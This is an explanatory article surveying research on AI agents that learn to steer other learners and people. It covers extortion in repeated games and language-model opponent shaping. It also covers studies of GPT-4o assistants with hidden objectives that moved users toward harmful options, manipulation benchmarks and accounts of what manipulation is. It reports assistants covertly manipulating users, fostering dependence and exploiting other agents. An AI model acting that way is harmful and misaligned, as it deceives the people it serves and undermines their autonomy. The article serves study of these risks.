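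In the Coin Game, a player loses points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. M-FOS scored 44.26 against an ordinary PPO learner, which scored −24.62, while two PPO learners playing each other scored 4.25 each. M-FOS had taught the other player to take more of its own coins and fewer of M-FOS's, which raised the combined score from 8.50 to 19.64, but all of the gain went to M-FOS.

### Language models as steering agents

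Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models could steer one another in this way. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model. The researchers trained each pair from five random seeds, then had it play 100 games of 20 rounds. Each player gave its move as a single letter.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each. If only one player defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table includes their four other games:

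| Game | Two naive learners | Steering model | Its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

Extortion cannot earn more than 3.67 a round with these payoffs, so the steering model earned more than any extortionate policy could. It was defecting in nearly every round against a target that nearly always cooperated. During training, it had first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the target kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Against targets that started out less cooperative, it cooperated for longer before exploiting them.

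The scores are not directly comparable with those of M-FOS. Lu and colleagues averaged scores over a whole series in which the target kept learning, while Garcia Segura and colleagues measured play after training, when neither model was still learning. A score of 0.10 therefore shows what the target had learned to accept by the end of training, but not how long it would have kept accepting it.

The target may have stopped trying to defect and so had no chance to discover that defection brought a higher reward. Another experiment by the same researchers gives this explanation some support. When they listed the actions in the opposite order in the prompt, both models started out cooperating about 99% of the time, and in some runs the models' policies didn't change at all. Steering worked only after the researchers added a reward for trying both actions.

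The stag hunt had a very different result, although the steering model's only objective was again to maximise its own return. Two hunters who both choose stag get 4 each, and two who both choose hare get 1 each. Without steering, 90% of the pairs settled on hare, but with steering every pair learned to hunt stag, which was best for both. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus, the researchers doubled the steering model's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the target's payoffs unchanged. The steering model then taught its target to cooperate and cooperated in return. The target's outcome depended on which result gave the steering model the highest return.

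The researchers compared the full method with an ordinary learner that saw a summary of the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, this learner and its opponent both scored 1.00. In chicken, the learner's score depended on which letters stood for its opponent's moves. It scored 2.60 against 1.38 with the original letters, but only 1.00 against 3.00 after the researchers changed them. The letters affected how likely the opponent was to swerve at the start, which explained the learner's apparent advantage. The full method won with both sets of letters.

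Steering was weaker when the prompt showed the payoffs in a table instead of a sentence. With the table, the steering model earned 3.50 in the prisoner's dilemma and its target earned 0.53. The researchers also adjusted the steering model's training settings for each game and for some of the opponents, while the targets' settings stayed mostly the same. An agent facing an unfamiliar target might not have the chance to do this.

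The larger limitation is that all these results come from one small model choosing between two letters. Models that can talk to each other could make promises, threaten or explain themselves, and Garcia Segura and colleagues note that this could make steering easier or harder. They trained steering models only against naive learners, so the experiments don't show what happens when both models try to steer.

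### When both sides try to extort

Two agents that play fixed extortionate policies against each other do no better than if they both always defected. If both use an extortion factor of 3, each player's gain over mutual defection has to be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players average −2, the payoff for mutual defection.

Learning changes the result, because each player now has a reason to give in. A player facing an extortionate policy raises its own score by cooperating more, and when both respond in this way, both become more cooperative. Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain how cooperation can develop among self-interested agents:

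1. An agent that can influence a naive learner finds that extortion pays, which draws it away from constant defection.
2. When two such agents meet, each one's attempt at extortion pushes the other towards cooperation.
3. Training therefore needs both kinds of encounter, since naive learners provide the reason to learn extortion and other steering agents turn it into cooperation.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested whether this process needs separate naive learners. Their agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each payoff was 2 higher than in the version used earlier, so mutual cooperation was worth 1 a round and mutual defection 0. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy whose moves depended only on the previous round. The researchers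 drew the five probabilities that defined each fixed policy at random, and they never told the agents who they were playing.

To do well in this mixture, an agent has to work out during the game what kind of player it is facing. Its parameters don't change while it plays, but its network keeps a memory of the moves so far and can adjust its behaviour accordingly, which is called *in-context learning*. Because it adapts in this way, other agents can steer it within a single game. Between games, training changes its parameters, and it can learn to steer other agents by exploiting how they adapt.

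Agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other, both with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, A2C, and with a new one, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict how a game will continue and uses its predictions to choose moves. Neither algorithm calculates how the other player learns.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. In one experiment, they told each agent at the start whether it was facing another learner or a fixed policy, and gave it the action probabilities of any fixed policy. In another, they removed the fixed policies, so that agents trained only against one other learner. Both changes led to mutual defection. The researchers conclude that cooperation depends on agents having to identify their opponents during play, because otherwise they don't adapt in a way that others can exploit.

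The first experiment also has a simpler explanation. An agent that knows it is facing a learner can develop a separate policy for learners, and may never apply what it learned about rewarding cooperation while playing against fixed policies. So the researchers' separate tests of each step are more informative.

A PPI agent trained only against fixed policies learned to find a good reply to each one within a game. Its parameters were then frozen, and a new agent was trained against it. The new agent learned to take the larger share by exploiting how the frozen agent adapted. When two agents that had learned extortion played each other while both continued training, they became more cooperative during each game, and training then strengthened this tendency from one game to the next.

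The results were less clear with A2C. The new A2C agent earned about 1.25 a round from its frozen opponent, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation, but its behaviour was irregular and looked less like standard extortion. The PPI agent behaved more like an extortioner but earned only about 0.9, slightly less than mutual cooperation. When two A2C agents that had learned to exploit others met, they first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Mutual extortion can therefore lead agents to start cooperating without ensuring that they continue, though both algorithms did reach cooperation in the mixed pool.

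### Do equals cooperate while unequal agents exploit?

These results suggest that, in general, agents with equal power to steer will cooperate and a stronger agent will exploit a weaker one. Consistent with this, two M-FOS agents playing the prisoner's dilemma averaged −1.01 each, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation, and most of their final policies were close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, far more than two ordinary learners. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues from this that a world of only M-FOS agents would be as prosocial as possible, while M-FOS agents among weaker learners would exploit them unless trained to maximise everyone's average reward.

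But equality alone is not enough to produce cooperation. Two naive learners are equals, and they defect. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained only against each other also defected, although they had the same networks and algorithm. The two M-FOS agents cooperated, but they had started their training against naive learners. The Foundation's article lists the stability of M-FOS against itself as an open question.

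Two agents that can steer each other may also do worse than two that cannot. In Lu and colleagues' version of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the driver who swerves loses 1, and each driver loses 100 in a crash. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, which works well for making naive learners swerve, and it averaged 0.94 against them. Two LOLA agents each tried to force the other to swerve and averaged −85.96, so they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Two naive learners averaged about zero.

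The games differ in what happens when both players make demands at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, two extortionate policies produce mutual defection, where each player scores 1 less per round than under mutual cooperation and can still improve its score by giving in. In chicken, even the first few crashes greatly reduce both players' scores. Each LOLA agent also models the other as a naive learner that will give way. M-FOS does not make this assumption, and it averaged −0.01 against itself in chicken.

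A more capable agent doesn't always win, either. In chicken, the result between M-FOS and the more short-sighted LOLA depended on which agent could commit first. M-FOS had to start each series with a random policy, and LOLA had committed to going straight before M-FOS could influence it. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its first policy as well, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

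Unequal agents can also both benefit. The steering language model tripled its target's score in the stag hunt, and a naive learner did better in the prisoner's dilemma against LOLA than against another naive learner. Even M-FOS and LOLA came to cooperate in that game when Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with PPO.

The rule therefore describes the repeated prisoner's dilemma under certain kinds of training better than it describes steering in general. Whether the target gains or loses from being steered depends on the payoffs, how far ahead the steering agent looks, and whether the target can reduce what that agent gains by exploiting it.

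Equality may not last in any case. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article suggests that someone could train a higher-order version of M-FOS to exploit M-FOS itself. If the only defence is a more sophisticated learning algorithm, those who can afford the extra computing power will have an advantage.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DUOS, a method meant to prepare an agent for this kind of attack. DUOS trains a network to update an agent's policy after each match, based on the agent's own experience. Once trained, the network doesn't need access to the other player's policy, rewards or learning rule. In six further rounds, the researchers train opponents to exploit the current version of DUOS, then continue training DUOS against a mixture of opponents that includes them.

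Lee and colleagues report that DUOS ranked first overall, and first in games against itself, in a tournament covering four two-action games and the Coin Game. This is weaker evidence that equals cooperate than it appears, because when DUOS trains against itself, the method credits both copies with the average of their two scores, so each is rewarded directly when the other scores. When DUOS trains against naive learners, it gets credit only for its own score. Some of the difference between how DUOS treats equals and weaker agents is therefore built into its training.

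Another 2026 paper, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, moves further from small games by applying Advantage Alignment to investment decisions. It describes the method as suitable for more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information. With more than two agents, "equal" and "unequal" no longer cover all the possibilities, since several weaker agents might act together against a stronger one.

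*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) steers what another player believes instead of how it learns. The method calculates how the target's beliefs will change over several observations and chooses actions that shift them to the agent's advantage. Depending on the rewards, this can mean encouraging cooperation, hiding information or causing confusion. The method improved behaviour in some controlled games where the players' interests partly conflicted. In more complex games with hidden roles, the results depended on how accurately the agent estimated future rewards and on the size of its learning signals.

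## Steering people: experiments and results

Researchers can't restart a person as they can a learning program. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) therefore trained a steering agent against an imitation of people:

1. They recorded people's choices in a simple task and fitted a recurrent neural network to the records, so that it predicted a person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards.
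2. They trained the steering agent by reinforcement learning, with this network as its target.
3. They let the trained agent run the task for new participants. The network followed each participant's choices and gave the agent a running estimate of what that person would do next.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two options, either of which could carry a reward. Before each choice, the steering agent decided which options would carry one, aiming to get people to choose a target option as often as possible. It had to place the same number of rewards on both options, so it couldn't reward the target more often. New participants still chose the target about 70% of the time. People saw only the reward on the option they picked, so they usually missed a reward placed on the other option when they were unlikely to choose it.

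In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw one symbol and hold back when they saw another. The steering agent controlled only the order of the symbols, and people made roughly a quarter more mistakes than with a random order.

The third task was a trust game played over several rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and sent some of them to a trustee. The amount sent was tripled, and the trustee decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to maximise its own earnings and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

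Both versions of the trustee have a reason to influence the participant. If the participant sends 10, the self-interested trustee holds 30 and would earn most in that round by keeping it all. But the participant would probably send less next time, so returning a share can be a way to earn more later. The fair trustee also needs the participant to send money, because if the participant sends nothing, the round ends at 20 to 0 and the trustee can't change that. If the participant sends at least 5, the trustee can make the split exactly equal. The same training method worked for both objectives. With new participants, the self-interested version ended up with more money and the fair version with a smaller gap between the players.

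These tasks were short and artificial, and the steering agent controlled most of what the participants experienced. The method also needs recordings of people doing the same task, so it doesn't transfer directly to a situation nobody has recorded.

### How the machine's learning rule decided where people settled

A machine can also learn to steer people without a model trained on earlier participants. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) ran three experiments in which a machine learned from the person it was playing with. Each experiment had 20 participants, recruited online, and lasted 10 to 14 minutes.

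The participant moved a cursor sideways to choose a number h, while the machine chose a number m that the participant couldn't see. A bar on the screen showed the participant's cost, and the instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. The two costs were:

- person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125
- machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both numbers are 0. Each player controls only one of the numbers, so neither can reach its own optimum alone.

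In the first experiment, the machine used direct optimisation. It treated h as fixed and moved m in the direction that lowered its own cost, which was towards h. Chasnov and colleagues varied how fast it did this. At the slowest setting, the machine kept m fixed at −0.2. The person's best reply to that is also −0.2, and this pair of choices is the game's Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, m copied h almost immediately, which made the person the leader because they were in effect choosing both numbers. People then settled near 0.2, where their own cost was much lower.

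In the second experiment, the machine tried to take the person's response into account. It played two trials that differed by a small constant added to m and measured how much h changed. It then chose the best rule for setting m given that response, and repeated the process ten times. But people adjusted to each new rule, so the response the machine had measured soon changed. This learning process helped the person and raised the machine's cost.

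The third machine set m = L × h and searched for the best value of L. It tried two slightly different values in consecutive trials, compared its own costs, and moved L in the direction of lower cost. The person had adapted to each value of L before the machine measured the result, so the comparison included that adaptation.

The formulas show why this works. The person's best choice is h = 0.2 when L is 1 and about 0.09 when L is 0.7. At L = 5/11, the terms that gave the person a reason to move away from zero cancel out, so the best choice is h = 0. The machine's number is then also 0, which is the best outcome under the machine's objective.

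The table gives the points where theory predicts that play will settle, with the costs that follow from the formulas:

| Machine's learning rule | Person's h, machine's m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Fast direct optimisation | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Best reply to the measured response | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Search for the best L | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

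The cost functions were the same in all three experiments, so the differences come from how the machine learned. The third machine got its ideal result while the person kept making the best available choice. The person was worse off when steered than with a fast direct optimiser, but better off than with a machine that didn't adapt.

The measurements mostly followed these predictions. In the third experiment, people's choices moved clearly from the second row of the table towards the last, and the machine's final cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible, but the final value of L differed from the predicted one. In the second experiment, the machine's rule changed significantly but the players' numbers did not. With only 20 people, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that a prediction was exactly right.

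Participants saw an exact, immediate display of their own cost, which people rarely have outside a laboratory. They were easy to steer because the machine could rely on them to reply well. Someone who noticed the pattern could have accepted a higher cost for a while to change what the machine learned. Chasnov and colleagues point out that the machine could then reason at a still higher level, but they didn't observe such an escalation.

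### Robots and game partners

Research on robots often describes influence over people but tests it on programmed partners. Xie and colleagues explained their method, LILI, with the example of a daily commute, but no real drivers took part in the tests. In their air-hockey experiment, LILI trained against an arm programmed to change its aim based on what had happened in the previous interaction. LILI learned to exploit this rule and blocked more shots than a standard learner that ignored it. The main results therefore show that a robot can learn how a partner changes and exploit the pattern, provided the pattern is regular. A person might not follow such a rule, or might drop it after noticing that it wasn't working.

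Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested their agents with real people in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely on existing recordings, so the agent doesn't have to experiment on anyone while it learns. They used recordings of pairs of people playing a cooperative cooking game, often not very well.

The agent could learn to influence its partner by combining parts of different games, even if no recording showed one player successfully influencing the other. Suppose one recording shows that players tend to pick up an ingredient left in front of them, and another shows that a player holding that ingredient then makes a more valuable dish. The agent can infer that leaving the ingredient there will improve the team's score, even if nobody in the recordings did it for that reason.

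Hong and colleagues found that such agents could steer their human partners towards better play, including on tasks that weren't in the recordings. When the agent also tracked its partner's past behaviour, it could affect the partner's underlying strategy and not only the next move. The person and the agent wanted the same score, so this influence resembles the safety wheels on the child's bicycle.

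### Conversational agents with hidden objectives

A language model can influence what a person believes as well as what they do. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first was neutral, with instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for moving the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

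Each participant worked through three scenarios, all about purchases or all about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options included a product that probably didn't exist and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns and rated them again. The results were:

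| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

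The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful switches in purchases, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden objective. The effect is large either way. Adding the list of tactics caused few additional harmful switches, so the model apparently needed only an objective to find effective things to say.

Most participants didn't seem to recognise that the assistant was steering them. In the purchasing scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden objective found it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral one. In the hidden-objective group, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked about one. This rose to 29% for the assistant that also had the list of tactics, so the tactics may have made the influence easier to notice without making it stronger.

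Participants judged options for an imaginary user, and the products had no brand names. With no money at stake and little knowledge to draw on, they may have been more willing to follow advice. Many ratings were also unstable, since more than a quarter of purchasing decisions moved to a harmful option even with the neutral assistant, which had no hidden objective.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to those people actually ask, about careers, money, privacy, health, relationships and similar subjects. The study, called PUPPET after its accompanying criteria for manipulation, had 1,035 participants. Each chose a topic, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

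The assistant had a harmful hidden objective, a prosocial one or none. For someone who felt lonely, the harmful objective might be to make the person depend on the assistant, and the prosocial one to encourage support from other people. Half of the assistants also received the participant's answers to a questionnaire about personality, values and background. Average movement towards the hidden objective, in points, was:

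| Hidden objective | Without personal information | With personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |

Personal information made no significant difference. Harmful objectives moved people much more than prosocial ones, but Shen and colleagues note that people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would leave less room for change. To test whether harmful arguments are more persuasive in themselves, a study would need harmful and prosocial statements that people start out agreeing with equally.

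The same study reports that people changed their ratings by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction. The average change towards the hidden objective is a better measure of steering, because the 16-point figure includes people whose assistant had no hidden objective, and individual changes varied so much that random movement alone could produce an average this large. A smaller replication, in which 115 people talked to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also found an average change of about 16 points, but that figure has the same weakness.

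### Can anyone predict who will change their mind?

A steering agent needs some idea of how its target will respond, and so does anyone who wants to detect steering. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the transcript and each participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted and actual changes in rating had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, and giving it the participant's personal details as well did not improve its predictions.

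A correlation of 0.46 means that the predictions account for about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions were wrong by 14.3 points on average, a small improvement on the error of about 16 points from predicting no change for everyone. According to the abstract, models underestimate how much people change. In the detailed results, however, GPT-4o predicted too little change on average, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 predicted too much.

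The researchers also tried several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, and none of them correlated well with changes in belief. Counting suspicious messages is a poor way to measure how much steering has taken place, because a message that looks manipulative can have no effect and one that looks harmless can change someone's mind.

This matters for benchmarks that contain no people, such as *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026). It compared 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios, such as requests for emotional support or for advice on a purchase. Each conversation lasted four turns, with GPT-4o playing the user. A separate GPT-4o judge used the assistant's replies and private reasoning to score it from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. The judge also scored how well the simulated user kept its independence.

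Four models had average totals above 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They were also among the most capable in the group, but GPT-5.4 was similarly capable and scored lower.

Yue and colleagues then changed the assistant's instructions. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 when they instructed it to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking, and fell by 1.41 when they instructed it to respect the user's autonomy. For GPT-5.4, neither instruction had much effect on the simulated user's independence. The stated objective can therefore change a model's behaviour considerably, but the effect varies by model.

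Higher manipulation scores were associated with much lower independence in the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89). This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because an AI judge gave both scores from the same conversations. Anything that made a conversation look manipulative could also have made the user look less independent. The total manipulation score also includes some strategies that had no clear relation to independence, and one, deliberately holding back ability, that was associated with slightly more of it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a simulated user may not resist as a real person would. CogManip is therefore more useful for comparing what models say under different instructions than for estimating how many people they would steer.

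### How persuasive are current models?

The strongest evidence about real people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

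The table gives each group's average effect compared with the control group. The figure for AI follows from its measured advantage over the human groups:

| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
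| AI | About 12.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had around eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI average.

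The AI's main advantage was the amount it could write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 a conversation to about 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims tended to have a larger effect, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. The experiment changed speed, length and content together, so it can't show that the claims were responsible.

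The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years. But giving away part of a small, newly earned bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment.

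The effects on attitudes mostly faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their attitudes again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

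### One conversation or many

These persuasion results show how much a model can change someone's mind in one conversation. The model could adapt to what the person had said so far, but it had no context from earlier conversations with them, and its instructions gave it no reason to accept a worse result today for a better one next month.

The same is largely true of the studies with hidden objectives. PUPPET measured one conversation per person. Sabour and colleagues gave each participant three scenarios, but designed them as separate decisions rather than steps towards a later goal. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to harmful options slightly more often as the session went on. They may have become less wary of the assistant, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance.

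The Dezfouli and Chasnov experiments come closer to steering as a meta-game, because their machines changed people's behaviour over a series of choices or trials. But each series lasted minutes, and participants could respond only by pressing a key, sending money or moving a cursor. The strongest evidence for steering over repeated encounters therefore comes from very simple tasks, while the evidence for language models comes mostly from single conversations.

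The effect of repeated conversations can't be calculated by adding up the effects of single ones. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive model once a month, and each conversation shifts their attitude by 12.9 points at first, of which 1.9 remain after ten months. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, about 17%, the total shift right after the tenth conversation would be about 63 points. If it drops to 1.9 within the first month and stays there, the total would be 30. The follow-up measured attitudes only once, so its result fits both patterns.

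Both totals also assume that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. It might work less well, because someone who already agrees can shift less, or because the person has become suspicious. It might work better if the model has learned which arguments affect that person, or if the person has come to trust it. An experiment could measure this by assigning each person one of two models to talk to every month. Both models would be equally persuasive in a first conversation, but only one would have a memory of earlier conversations and an objective that covered the whole series. Any difference between their later results would come from steering across conversations.

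## When steering becomes manipulation

A coach, an employer and a swindler can all give something up today to change what someone does next month. Each has an instrumental control incentive on the other person's behaviour, so having that incentive doesn't distinguish manipulation from other steering. Neither does the training method. Using the same method and objective, the steering models of Garcia Segura and colleagues led some targets to hunt stag, which was best for both players, and others to keep cooperating with a defector.

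Whether a steering policy is manipulative must therefore depend on more than its mechanism. Philosophers have looked mainly at what the target knows about the influence, how it affects the target's reasoning, and whose interests it serves.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers someone reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Robert Noggle surveys the rival definitions of manipulation, including his own, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026).

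One influential view is that manipulation is hidden. Roessler and Susser (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence a person's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In work with Helen Nissenbaum, they call an influence hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Hidden influence reduces a person's control over their own decision because they can't allow for it, as they could if they knew that a friend wanted to talk them out of a purchase.

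A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Most people would call the nagging manipulative, but the parent knows exactly what the teenager is doing and why. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention must be hidden, but the teenager's intention is plain too. Another reply is that nagging isn't manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that people who know about an influence are persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. This keeps the definition but departs somewhat from ordinary language, because a parent who gives in to nagging could have said no, which isn't usually true of someone under coercion.

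Other accounts define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. On Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, so deceiving someone and provoking excessive guilt are both kinds of manipulation. This definition falls between two extremes. Requiring manipulation to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, would exclude almost everything, while counting every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for an interview.

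Nagging is a problem here as well, because it may leave the parent with no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle replied in 2025 that pressure causes a different mistake by getting people to act against their own better judgement. This fits a parent who pays for the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea, but not one who sensibly decides that a quiet house is worth the price.

Philosophers also dispute whose ideals matter. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. In the 1996 form of that account, manipulation depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting belief or emotion as faulty. A steering program probably has no view about which emotions suit a situation, so this version would rarely apply to one. Other philosophers ask whether the belief or emotion is actually faulty. Michael Klenk suggests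 instead that manipulators are negligent, in that they use a method without caring whether it shows the target good reasons. This describes many steering policies fairly well. For example, M-FOS maximises an objective that depends on how the target will respond, not on whether the target has good reason to respond that way.

Joel Rudinow argued in 1978 that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness, and that pressure counts as manipulation only when it is directed at such a weakness. But some weaknesses are hard to avoid using. For example, patients are more likely to agree to an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. The surgeon has to put one of these figures first, and either choice will sway the patient.

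The encyclopedia replies with the example of a passenger on a crowded subway car who is on his way to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, deliberately using a person's weakness can be objectionable even when some effect on it was inevitable. The example doesn't settle which deliberate uses are objectionable, and philosophers haven't agreed on that.

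In the last account, Anne Barnhill defines manipulation much as Noggle did in 1996, but adds that the resulting fault must be of a kind that is typically, or in that situation probably, against the target's self-interest. However, a friend might manipulate a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner, and is tempted to go back, into keeping to her decision. This serves her interests and her own considered choice. Barnhill's "typically" leaves room for this case, because a method that usually harms people can occasionally help someone. The other possible reply is that harm affects how wrong manipulation is but is not part of what makes it manipulation.

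### Four dimensions and how to measure them

Carroll and colleagues draw on these accounts to describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these dimensions into a definition, and they describe difficulties with each.

A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so raises its reward in training. This is the easiest dimension to measure in a steering policy, because the meta-level objective is explicit and the formula for an instrumental control incentive applies directly. Carroll and colleagues add that a longer horizon gives more opportunities for manipulation. A recommender can't get a user addicted with a single post, but it might with a long series.

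An incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A language model can learn manipulative tactics from the novels and web pages in its training data without being rewarded for influencing people. A system may also fail to learn the behaviour its incentive rewards, as happened in some of Garcia Segura and colleagues' runs.

*Intent* is meant to exclude accidents. A program that tries random actions during training may take a manipulative one by chance, with no tendency to repeat it. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same idea to interpret a ban on manipulative techniques used "purposefully".

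An experimenter can measure intent by changing how the target responds and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. This method is similar to the formal tests of intention, and it is difficult to apply to trained policies and language models for the same reasons.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest way to measure it is to ask them, but people can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them encourages them to say yes. Researchers could instead test how well people understand the system, but even the designers of a large neural network might do badly. It's also unclear whether people would need to know how the system was trained, how it makes decisions, or just that they are dealing with one.

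A steering policy makes this harder because its purpose may be apparent only across a series of interactions. Someone could understand every message from an assistant, and its immediate aim, without noticing that the early messages were meant to build trust for a later one. A questionnaire after each conversation would not reveal that purpose.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of *harm* under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it, so whether steering is harmful depends on what would have happened instead. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, different alternatives can lead to opposite conclusions. A target that always cooperates with the factor-3 extortion policy does better than two naive learners do against each other, but worse than it would have if the steering agent had cooperated fairly.

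With people, one option is to compare them with how they were at the start, but this treats every change as harm, including what a reader learns from the news. Another is to estimate how they would have changed without the system. For a recommender, though, "without the system" could mean posts in chronological order, random posts, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. People might also have become more polarised without the recommender, and it isn't obvious that a system should preserve that result.

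Some researchers avoid these judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises. The program has an incentive to change what the student believes, and would be useless without one. The student may also have asked for this influence.

### Identifying manipulation and judging it

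An influence that is covert but helpful gets a mixed result on the four dimensions. The PUPPET criteria of Shen and colleagues deal with this by separating whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong, as the encyclopedia also does.

Three features help to identify manipulation:

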